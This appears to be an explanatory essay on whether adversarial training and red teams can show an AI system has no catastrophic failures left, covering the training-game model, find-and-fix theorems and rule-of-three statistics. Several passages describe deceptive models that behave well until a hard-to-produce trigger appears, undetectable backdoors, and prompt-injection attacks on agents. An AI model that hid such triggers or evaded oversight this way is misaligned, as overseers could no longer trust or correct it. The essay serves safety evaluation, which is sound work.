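# Learning with catastrophes: how far a red team's search can show that an AI system has no catastrophic failures left

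## What it means to train against catastrophes

Adversarial training is a method for making AI systems reliable in the worst case. An adversary, a person or a program, searches for situations in which the system fails. Developers train the system on those failures, and the search begins again. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, which could be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. AI companies now apply the method to language models and to agents that browse the web or run code. A red team is an adversary that works for the developer or an outside evaluator, so that someone can fix the failures it finds. The term comes from military exercises.

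At some point the red team may stop finding failures. The system may be free of dangerous failures, or the red team may have run out of ideas, and a developer deciding whether to release the system needs to know which.

### Why a good average is not enough

In most machine learning, a developer runs a system on many examples, scores the results and adjusts the system to raise the average score. This works well when no single decision matters much, because the developer can collect the system's mistakes and retrain it while the total damage stays small. A catastrophe is a failure so bad that it must not happen even once, so retraining afterwards comes too late. An example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian.

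Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give a numerical example in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Suppose a car company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so it scores each good mile as +1 and each accident as −100 million. A car that causes one accident every 10 million miles then has an expected value of about −9 per mile, although 99.99999% of its miles are faultless. Test drives would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the car has a 99% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an accident. To be reasonably confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles.

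The same thing happened when they trained simulated humanoid bodies to stand without falling. The median body fell about once in 110,000 episodes (runs from start to finish). A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have only about a 9% chance of seeing a fall. A 95% chance would require more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the training took.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that a failure can escape ordinary training because it is improbable or because it arises only in situations unlike those in training. Such a difference between testing and use is called distribution shift. Enough sampling from the old situations will in principle find a failure that is merely improbable, but it can't find one that occurs only in new situations, so someone has to search for those failures deliberately.

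### Christiano's model

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed a simple model of learning with catastrophes. In this model, an agent goes through a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. The model also covers a classifier that labels pictures, where each transcript is one picture and its label.

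The agent is trained with the help of a catastrophe oracle, which is a person, model or team that reads a transcript and judges whether it is catastrophic. During training, the developer can show the oracle any transcript, including one that never arose in a real episode, so training can begin before the agent has had any contact with the world. Once the agent is deployed, the oracle is no longer available, because nobody has time to review each action before the agent takes it. Cost also limits review. Ziegler and colleagues note that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions.

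The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them.

Counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a bad decision keeps the task possible. If transcripts were judged only by outcomes and the environment could do anything, some environments would end in disaster whatever the agent did, and training could not prevent it. Christiano's model assumes that some way of behaving never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The agent's target is to earn as much reward as the best such behaviour available to it.

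Requiring situations to be plausible rules out nonsense, but deciding which ones are plausible takes judgement. An oracle that is too lax will have the agent training on impossible situations, while one that is too strict will reject odd situations that do occasionally occur, which are the ones a red team is most useful for.

Christiano measures performance by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. Both are necessary because an agent could avoid catastrophes by doing nothing useful. In a variant of the model, the developer first trains the agent on many episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only performance in later use counts. Ziegler and colleagues use much the same measures for what they call high-stakes reliability. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, they substitute two proxies: how often the system fails on examples adversaries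 built to make it fail, and how hard it is to find a new failure. These proxies are workable, but they depend on the adversary as well as on the system, so a system may score well only because the adversary is weak.

### The oracle in practice

The whole model depends on the oracle's verdicts. A human judge may be good enough for a weak system. A more capable system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano proposed using a team of humans and AI systems, more competent than the system being trained, as the judge in this case.

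Deciding what counts as a failure is harder than it sounds, even for today's chatbots. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated judges from this literature to the same 1,040 responses from two language models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled the responses by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. The judges' attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a failure) ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

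The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 responses and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had labeled as successes. One widely used moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 responses that the human had not counted, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels come from a single annotator, who could not verify every claim, and harmful chat is much milder than catastrophe. Still, when the oracle misses a failure, that failure never reaches the training data, and the search appears to have found fewer failures than it did.

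### The training game

With unlimited computing power the developer could try the agent in every possible environment, collect each catastrophic transcript and train on it until none remained. There are far too many environments for that. Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, B, who plays the part of the environment against the agent, A. Before each real episode the two play as follows:

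1. The developer sets a counter to zero.
2. A and B take turns. B supplies what A observes, A responds with an action, and so on until the transcript is complete.
3. The oracle judges the transcript. If it is catastrophic, the developer adds it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, and sets the counter back to zero.
4. If it is not catastrophic, the developer adds it to B's training data with a reward of −1, raises the counter by one, and the two play again.
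5. When N games in a row have passed without a catastrophe, A goes on to its real episode.

The developer chooses N. Both A and B learn. As A stops failing in one kind of situation, B is no longer rewarded for producing it, so training pushes B toward other kinds.

As an invented example, suppose a household robot tidies kitchens and N is 1,000. In an early game, B constructs a kitchen where someone has left a gas ring burning, and asks the robot to clear the table. The robot puts a pile of newspapers on the lit stove. Both of the oracle's conditions hold, because people do leave gas rings on and putting paper on a flame is a terrible decision. The robot gets −1, B gets +1, and the counter stays at zero.

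After retraining, the robot looks for a flame before it puts anything on a stove. B builds forty more kitchens with gas rings and loses a point on each. It then tries newspapers that catch fire at room temperature, and the oracle rejects the scene as implausible. The counter is now at 41. Then B builds a kitchen with an old electric stove, whose iron plates get hot enough to burn paper without glowing. The robot looks, sees no flame and puts the newspapers down. B wins again, and the counter goes back to zero.

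The robot may learn any of several rules from this second fire. "Keep paper off stoves" would have prevented both fires, but so would "check for flames, and watch out for iron plates". A robot that has learned the narrower rule could survive the next thousand games if B keeps building stoves, and still leave newspapers on an electric heater in its first real home. A robot that refuses to enter kitchens would also survive, so the second measure of performance is needed to detect this. Uesato and colleagues found a real case of the narrower kind of learning. One of their testing methods replayed the starting positions from which a humanoid had fallen during training. One humanoid did not fall in this test but still fell from other positions.

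Developers now play versions of this game at scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trains at the same time as a varied group of defenders, the models it tries to make fail. The attacker mainly uses prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the defender reads while working. OpenAI rewards the attacker for each valid failure and the defenders for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't win by doing nothing. Each scenario specifies what the attacker may control and what counts as a successful attack. These roughly correspond to Christiano's plausibility condition and his oracle, respectively, though a forbidden action caused by a prompt injection need not be anything like a catastrophe.

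A product already in use can go through the same cycle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all users. The company also feeds attacks seen in the wild into the cycle, and it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. This policy is reasonable for failures a company can survive and repair, but in Christiano's model a single catastrophe in a real episode is unrecoverable, so the red team has to find the failure before it happens there.

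### What a red team has in its favour

Christiano took some time to settle on his terms. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post that develops an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, described its approach as a form of red teaming. Christiano replied in a comment that he would call this adversarial training, and would keep "red team" for the people, or the powerful and hopefully trustworthy AI, who act as the adversary. He added that his own earlier post on red teams had probably overreached in its definition and given too little credit to the researchers who had developed adversarial training.

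A red team has some advantages over the world it stands in for. When it finds a failure, it can give the oracle the transcript to check, and nobody has to trust the red team's skill or motives. A null result, where the search finds no failure, comes with no such proof, so its value depends heavily on the searchers' skill and motives.

A red team also does not have to start real fires to test the robot. Its scenarios only need to be indistinguishable from reality to the model, so a convincing stream of camera images is enough. This advantage shrinks if the model can recognise a test and behaves well because of it. A developer's own red team may also have access to information that outsiders lack. OpenAI's attacker for the browser agent could test an attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before committing to it.

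However, a successful system will encounter far more situations in the world than any red team can give it. Christiano therefore says the red team should be "better than nature" at producing inputs that cause problems. It should be more likely to find the failures that could arise in the world than the world is to produce them, but it does not have to find every conceivable failure. This is clearly achievable in narrow settings. Uesato and colleagues built an adversary that learned where falls were likely from earlier, clumsier versions of each simulated humanoid. In the median case, it found a fall within 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. It was helped by having a simulator and by the falls resembling the earlier ones.

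The standard has to hold for each kind of failure separately. A red team could be a thousand times better than nature at finding hot stoves and never think of electric heaters. *Online Learning 2* states this condition mathematically. The learner trains on a guess about where catastrophes lie, and the guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that for every policy the learner might choose, it gives the inputs that are dangerous for that policy at least some fixed fraction of their true weight. The training time then depends on the size of that fraction and no longer on how small a risk of catastrophe the developer will accept. The post acknowledges that such a guess may be very difficult to find. Ziegler and colleagues similarly argue for adversarial training on the condition that the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs.

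### Three questions about an empty search

Suppose the kitchen robot has now survived its thousand games. It is easy to run together three questions about it.

The developer can tell whether the search has stopped finding failures by checking the count of failures found. Christiano argued that an exhaustive search must eventually stop finding failures in a competent learner, though a real adversary can stop finding them for other reasons.

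The counter may have stopped even though failures remain. B may have kept returning to scenarios about stoves, the oracle may have passed a transcript it should have caught, or the dangerous kitchen may be one that B cannot construct.

The developer can at least test whether a different searcher would also find nothing, by bringing in an adversary who had no part in the training. If the newcomer thinks of the electric heater on the first afternoon, the thousand clean games mostly reflected the limits of B's search. If the newcomer also finds nothing, that is some evidence that no catastrophic failures are left, and its strength depends on how differently and how hard the newcomer searched.

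## When finding and fixing failures must come to an end

In Christiano's training game, the adversary stops after N losses in a row. He set out the model in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted in 2019), where he also briefly argues that the failures must run out. The argument is easiest to follow for an exhaustive search, in which the developer retries every environment after each fix.

Each catastrophic transcript earns the agent −1. A policy (a complete way of behaving) that never acts catastrophically would have earned at least 0 in the same environment, so every failure puts the agent at least one point behind it. Christiano assumes the learner is competent, meaning it can fall only so far behind the best available policy before it catches up, so it can fail only a limited number of times. His limit is the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus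 the number of real episodes. The real episodes are included because the agent may earn up to one point more than the safe policy in each one, which could offset another failure in the search.

Suppose a program answers yes or no to the question "Is it safe to put paper here?" by majority vote among a million candidate rules, one of which never gives a catastrophic answer. Whenever the majority's answer turns out to be catastrophic, the developer throws out every rule that voted for it, which is at least half of those remaining. The safe rule is never thrown out. Halving a million 19 times leaves fewer than two, so the program can fail at most 19 times before only the safe rule is left.

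### The cost of looking everywhere

Making nineteen fixes would take little work, but finding the failures takes a lot, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. An episode of 100 observations, each with only two possible values, has about 10^30 possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion every second would need roughly 40 trillion years to try them all once. The developer has to complete at least one full pass, after the last fix, to know that no failures remain.

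This is why Christiano replaced the exhaustive search with a trained adversary. The limit on the number of failures still holds, because it depends on the learner and not on how the failures are found. Any adversary, strong or weak, must therefore eventually stop finding failures. But the developer can no longer infer that no failures are left, only that this adversary can't find them. Christiano wrote that the approach had serious problems and that he did not think it could work on its own.

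### Does a safe policy exist?

The argument also relies on Christiano's assumption that some policy is safe in every environment. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, called it somewhat strong. The assumption fails if the oracle's judgment is based only on outcomes and the environment can be anything. For example, if a kitchen's gas main explodes at noon whatever the robot does, no policy is safe there, and an exhaustive search would keep returning that kitchen.

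Shah saw two ways to repair the assumption: limit what the environment can do, or have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. Another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's oracle already judges both. Shah replied that the agent then learns to avoid only the catastrophes it could have foreseen, rather than all catastrophes. rmoehn thought some slack was reasonable, because an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend its resources on foreseeing disasters and neglect its task. They agreed that the post should have mentioned that the oracle must decide when an agent is accountable for what happened.

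Limiting the environment has a cost too. The guarantee then covers only situations inside the limit, and the world may not stay there.

### A theorem about finding and fixing

A developer who can't search everywhere might still find every failure by searching at random for long enough. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how long that would take. They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks, where an attack is a prompt, a conversation or a situation that makes the system fail. In each round of testing, every attack that hasn't been fixed has at least an ε chance of being found, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The developer permanently fixes the attacks found in each round before the next one starts.

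A single attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This holds even if the rounds are not independent. Majumdar and Chavan also checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, however small ε is, so with probability 1 the developer eventually closes every attack. After ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, the chance that any attack remains is at most δ. With a million possible attacks and 99% assurance, that is about 1,840 rounds if ε is 0.01 and about 18 million if ε is 0.000001.

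The length of the list has little effect on the number of rounds. At ε = 0.01, going from a million attacks to a billion adds only about 690 rounds. But making the attacks ten times harder to find multiplies the number of rounds by ten.

An ε of 0.01 is also more demanding than it looks. If each of a million open attacks has a 1% chance of being found per round, the first round will find 10,000 of them on average. A search that finds at most one attack per round cannot give every attack more than a one-in-a-million chance, so the figure of 18 million rounds applies to such a search.

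Majumdar and Chavan give an example of this slower kind of search, in which each round picks one of the N attacks at random. When k attacks have not yet been found, finding the next one takes N/k rounds on average. With a million attacks, it takes one round to find the first, an average of a million to find the last, and an average of about 14.4 million to find them all.

The process ends much sooner if fixes generalise. Suppose the million attacks fall into 1,000 families of 1,000, and fixing any one attack in a family fixes them all. The average then drops to about 7,500 rounds. A family that testers rarely come across can still delay the end, however many attacks it contains.

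### How the assumptions fare in real training

In practice, fixes often cover less than the developer intends. Majumdar and Chavan note that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working. Their theorem can account for some of these incomplete fixes. If a fix works only half the time, the chance of closing an attack in a given round halves, and finding and fixing the failures takes about twice as long, provided that failed fixes don't damage earlier ones.

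That proviso is hard to meet with a neural network. A programmer can add an entry to a list of blocked addresses without disturbing the rest, but retraining changes weights that many behaviours share. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's safety training. Even a low rate of reopening breaks the guarantee. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each closed attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reopening in each round. Once about 1% of the attacks are open, closed attacks reopen as fast as the developer closes others. Out of a million attacks, roughly 10,000 stay open however long the testing goes on. A developer can check for reopened attacks by replaying old ones after each update, but this covers only the attacks someone has already found.

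The assumption about discovery is the hardest to check, because ε describes the attack that is hardest to find, which nobody has found yet. Finding attacks often shows only that some attacks are easy to find. If there is an attack that the red team would never think of, or that the oracle would fail to recognise, ε is zero. Majumdar and Chavan say that generating more varied attacks does not show that the assumption holds either.

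The chance of discovery may fall over time, as it might when an adversary has used up its better ideas. The search is still certain to find an attack eventually if the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. If an attack's chance of discovery is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the search will eventually find it, although there is a 1% chance that it remains undiscovered after 99 rounds. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the search never finds the attack, even though every round could have found it. A good red team may therefore not be enough if the developer uses it less and less.

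Incidents after release also count as discoveries in the model, which makes sense for ordinary security flaws. But Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that the guarantee leaves out the harm an incident itself causes. If the incident is a catastrophe, that harm is what the training was supposed to prevent.

### A list that keeps growing

The theorem also holds only if the list of attacks stays fixed, but developers keep giving their systems new abilities, which allow new attacks. A model that can read longer inputs is open to attacks that would not fit in shorter ones, and a model with new tools can misuse them.

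Majumdar and Chavan model this as a limit on interaction length that rises without bound. Only finitely many attacks are possible at each limit, but the full list is infinite. Once an attack becomes possible, the chance that it is still open shrinks each round, as before. So with probability 1, the developer eventually closes every attack on the list.

This does not mean that the developer will ever have closed them all. Suppose the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the developer closes one per round in that order. Attack 5,000 is closed from round 5,000 onwards, but attack 5,001 is still open after that round. Every attack is eventually closed, yet after any round others are still open, and an attacker needs only one of them.

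A developer who stops extending the system can eventually find and fix all its failures, because only finitely many attacks are possible under any fixed limit. But each new capability adds attacks that no one has had a chance to find.

### Failures that no search can produce

Some failures have an ε of practically zero for any adversary. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that a security company published as a challenge, and when Hubinger wrote, no one knew its factors. Suppose a deceptive model (one that behaves well in training only so that it can do something else later) behaves well until it sees those factors. It can quickly check a proposed pair by multiplying them, but to trigger the bad behaviour, a red team would first have to factor the number. Someone may well publish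 the factors one day, and the model would then come across them in use.

A hash collision can also serve as the trigger. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints. Anyone can verify a collision quickly, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find one. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model can escape adversarial training by waiting for anything that is easier to recognise than to produce. The date is a more ordinary trigger than a number-theoretic puzzle, and an obvious candidate for a model trained on web text.

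No one could train the RSA trigger into a model by example, because there is no example to show it. The model would have to arrive at the plan by itself, or someone would have to write it into the weights. The RSA case therefore shows that a search can miss such a failure, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

Cryptographers have proved that people can deliberately build hidden failures into a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. A dishonest company could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering an application, for example in the last digits of the amount. The program would still pass the bank's accuracy tests.

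One of the backdoors constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Even a tester who could query the honest classifier and the backdoored one side by side could not feasibly find an input on which they differ. A red team limited to trying inputs would therefore get the same null result from both. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that these backdoors can persist through it.

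For two simpler types of model, they proved that a tester can't detect the backdoor even with the full weights and training data. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs rest on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and the models are far simpler than today's language models. Even so, the result matters for robustness. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could plant such a backdoor in it, they could produce a second classifier that a tiny change to any input would cause to fail, and no efficient test could tell it from the robust one.

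An attacker can't build a backdoor this strong just by adding bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved this for attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training can learn the trigger's rule from those labelled examples, a developer with as many examples can run the same training and recover the rule, but if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the developer's recovery rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

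This helps a developer who already has examples of the trigger, but a red team usually starts without any. Kaneko leaves open how hard they are to obtain. Access to the weights does not provide them, and an attacker can make them rare.

### Fixed guardrails and moving ones

Guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system will accept, might block some of the failures that the search misses. But Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can be complete. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

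The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Suppose the guardrails could prove the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until it finds a prompt for which the statement is proven, and outputs that prompt. Only the number n makes this program longer as n grows, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. For large n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement proven about its output. So the guardrails can't prove any such statement once n is large enough.

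Vassilev's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. It shows that guardrails can't prove how complex a prompt is, but blocking a prompt doesn't require that. Guardrails that rejected every prompt would let no harmful prompt through, though they would be useless. A version of the theorem for inputs of limited length has the same gap. Vassilev's practical observations are more convincing. Language is endlessly ambiguous, and current models accept inputs so long that no organisation could test every possible string.

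Majumdar and Chavan answer Vassilev by pointing out that real guardrails change. In their numbered list of attacks, the defence is incomplete after every round, yet an update eventually stops each attack. If a list is finite and updates eventually block every attack on it, the defence at that point is complete, so no theorem can establish that every available defence leaves a gap on that list. Vassilev would probably not object to the updating, since he recommends searching for new attacks and revising the guardrails to cover them. He also notes that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing an attack.

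Companies already work this way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends "break-fix cycles", several rounds of red teaming and repair that continue until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. The cycles are meant to make attacks more expensive, but the paper warns that the work will never be complete, partly because the rules a system should follow will change. In Majumdar and Chavan's economic model, an attacker gives up once the developer finds weaknesses and repairs break-ins fast enough. How fast depends on what an attack costs and what the attacker would gain.

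Deterrence of this kind works on people who count costs. It does nothing about accidents, which happen whether or not they pay.

### Ways round the search

A developer who can't find a trigger may still be able to keep it from reaching the system. The kitchen robot could receive a short list of objects and their positions instead of raw camera images. The list would be too short to contain the factors of a 617-digit number, and the adversary would have far fewer situations to search. But the robot would lose any detail the list leaves out, which might include the iron plate that is hot but not glowing.

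Adding random noise to an input is a milder version of the same idea. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can neutralise a backdoor even if no one has detected the backdoor, as long as the developer knows how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. But a dishonest trainer who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it, and the noise needed to counter a large change may make the classifier useless. Prompt filters are also limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter much faster than the model itself can catch every harmful prompt.

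Developers can also look inside the model. If the robot contains a check for the factors of RSA-2048, a developer who can read its internal workings may find the check without having the factors. Hubinger lists three ways to make this easier: better tools for inspecting a finished model, training that rewards a model for being understandable, and designs whose parts have separate, known functions. The undetectable backdoors limit this approach too, because no efficient test can find them even with full access to the weights.

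Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, combines inspection with the training game. The adversary only has to describe an input that would make the model fail, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave badly on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if so. One way to attempt this is to alter the model's internal states directly, as if it had seen such an input.

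Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model would behave unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. The first condition fails if the adversary may describe anything at all, because it can then ask about "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. The second fails if the descriptions are too narrow, because the adversary must then search for actual inputs again.

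Hubinger deals with this by having the overseer estimate how likely each description is to come true. The overseer multiplies the chance that a fitting input will turn up in use by the chance that the model would then behave unacceptably. Suppose the overseer estimates a 1 in 20 chance that the factors will appear and a 1 in 10 chance that the model will behave badly if they do. The risk is then 1 in 200, and the developer can train against it without factoring the number. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a related plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

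This moves the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer. An adversary can always offer the description "an input on which this model behaves unacceptably", and the overseer must work out whether any such input is likely to occur. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a strengthened version of the model, with people involved at least at first. If the model is deceptive, its overseer may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developer trusts as the overseer, and checking often enough that the model can't learn to fool the overseer between checks.

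The overseer has one advantage over a red team, because it doesn't need to catch the model failing. It starts out uncertain and clears a model only if it understands the model well enough that it would have noticed a problem. This test would reject a model with an undetectable backdoor, along with any honest model that looks the same to the overseer. The developer therefore has to find a model that is safe, useful and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and sees little chance for the approach if there is no way to make models that transparent.

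## What a search that finds nothing can show

A developer who can't confirm that a system is safe by looking inside it has to rely on testing. When the red team finds nothing, the developer's only evidence is the number of attempts made without finding a failure. Like an airline's record of no fatal crashes, this suggests that the risk is low but can't show that it is zero.

### The rule of three

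Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a developer tests it on n situations picked at random from those uses. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the developer can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

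(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to one of their examples. Radiologists use contrast agents to make scans easier to read. One long-used agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk. That limit is 12 times the old agent's risk, so the clean record can't show that the new agent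 is safer.

The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 1.78%, so the approximation is very close here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation to surgeons for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the approximation gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI systems, using AdvBench, a widely used benchmark with a fixed set of 520 test prompts. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

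Such a limit can still allow many catastrophes when a system has many users. A chatbot that fails catastrophically once in 10 million uses has a 99% chance of getting through 100,000 tests without a failure. Its developer could truthfully report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. But over a billion uses, the chatbot would cause about 100 catastrophes, and a failure rate at the reported limit would cause about 30,000. To lower the limit to one failure per billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

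The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It is not the probability that this system's rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues imagine a doctor who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. The limit still depends on the starting assumption even if the doctor claims to know nothing beforehand, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance, and these give very different limits when there are no failures to count. After ten trials without a failure, the limit could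 be anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

### How far a clean result moves belief

Kaur treats a test as a way to decide between two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe, with a failure rate of p, or it is acceptable, with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the chance that an unsafe system would produce one, divided by the chance that an acceptable system would. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. If the ratio is close to 1, the developer has learned almost nothing about whether the system is unsafe.

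With 520 prompts and p at 1%, a search would find no failures in an unsafe system 0.5% of the time and none in an acceptable system 7.4% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.07, so if the search finds nothing, a developer who initially saw a 50% chance that the system was unsafe should lower that estimate to 7%. With p at 0.1%, the search would find nothing 59% of the time in the unsafe system and 77% of the time in the acceptable one. The ratio is then 0.77, and the estimate should fall only from 50% to 44%.

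Halving the odds that a system has failure rate p takes about 1.4/p clean tests, which is 138 tests when p is 1% but 138,629 when p is 1 in 100,000. If the number of tests is capped, a clean benchmark therefore can't even halve the odds for failure rates below some threshold. Kaur puts this threshold at about 1 in 72,000 for a cap of 100,000 tests. Using a system that never fails as the comparison would make little difference, giving about 1 in 144,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of catastrophe is rarer than this, because nobody has reliable figures.

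The failure rate depends on what the oracle counts as a failure. An oracle that also flags near misses will find more failures, which may make the rate high enough for testing to measure again. The developer then needs some reason to think that near misses predict catastrophes.

The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should demand a likelihood ratio of at most 1/100, which takes 915 clean tests when p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If an unsafe release were a million times as bad as a delay, these numbers would only triple, because they grow with the logarithm of this factor. But a regulator who fears a worse disaster will also want to rule out lower failure rates, and each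 tenfold drop in p multiplies the number of tests by ten.

This way of weighing evidence can give odd results for catastrophes. In 520 prompts with p at 1%, an unsafe system would fail about five times and an acceptable one about two or three times, so seeing only one failure is evidence that the system is acceptable. That makes sense for harms that a company can tolerate at a low rate. But one verified transcript of a catastrophic failure proves that the system is capable of it, no matter how many other tests come back clean.

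### Why the red team's own error rates matter

Random prompts find rare failures slowly, and a red team can do better by searching for them directly. Kaur describes any testing procedure, whether a benchmark or a red team, by two probabilities. The procedure reports a failure with probability q1 if the system is unsafe and q0 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe for a run that reports no failure is then (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

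Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, so each has a 20% prior chance of being unsafe. A red team that reports failures in 90% of unsafe systems (q1 = 0.9) and 10% of safe ones (q0 = 0.1) reports them in 180 unsafe systems and 80 safe ones. Of the 740 systems with no reported failures, 20 are unsafe, or 2.7%. If q0 is 0.85 instead, the red team reports failures in 680 safe systems. Only 140 systems then have no reported failures, and the same 20 unsafe systems make up 14% of them.

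Both red teams succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, so a developer can't tell from that figure alone which is better. When a red team reports failures in nearly every system, a clean result from it may be just bad luck. By contrast, Kaur calculates that one clean campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark that an unsafe system fails once in 1,000. These rates are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them on any real red team.

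A red team can report a failure in a safe system for two reasons. If "safe" means that failures are rare enough to accept, a good red team may still find one. The oracle may also raise a false alarm, as the moderation tool in the study by Wan and colleagues did when it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. If "safe" means having no catastrophic failures at all, every failure reported in a safe system is a false alarm, and carefully checking the transcripts can remove most of these. The value of a clean result then depends almost entirely on q1, as this table shows for a system with a 20% prior chance of being unsafe.

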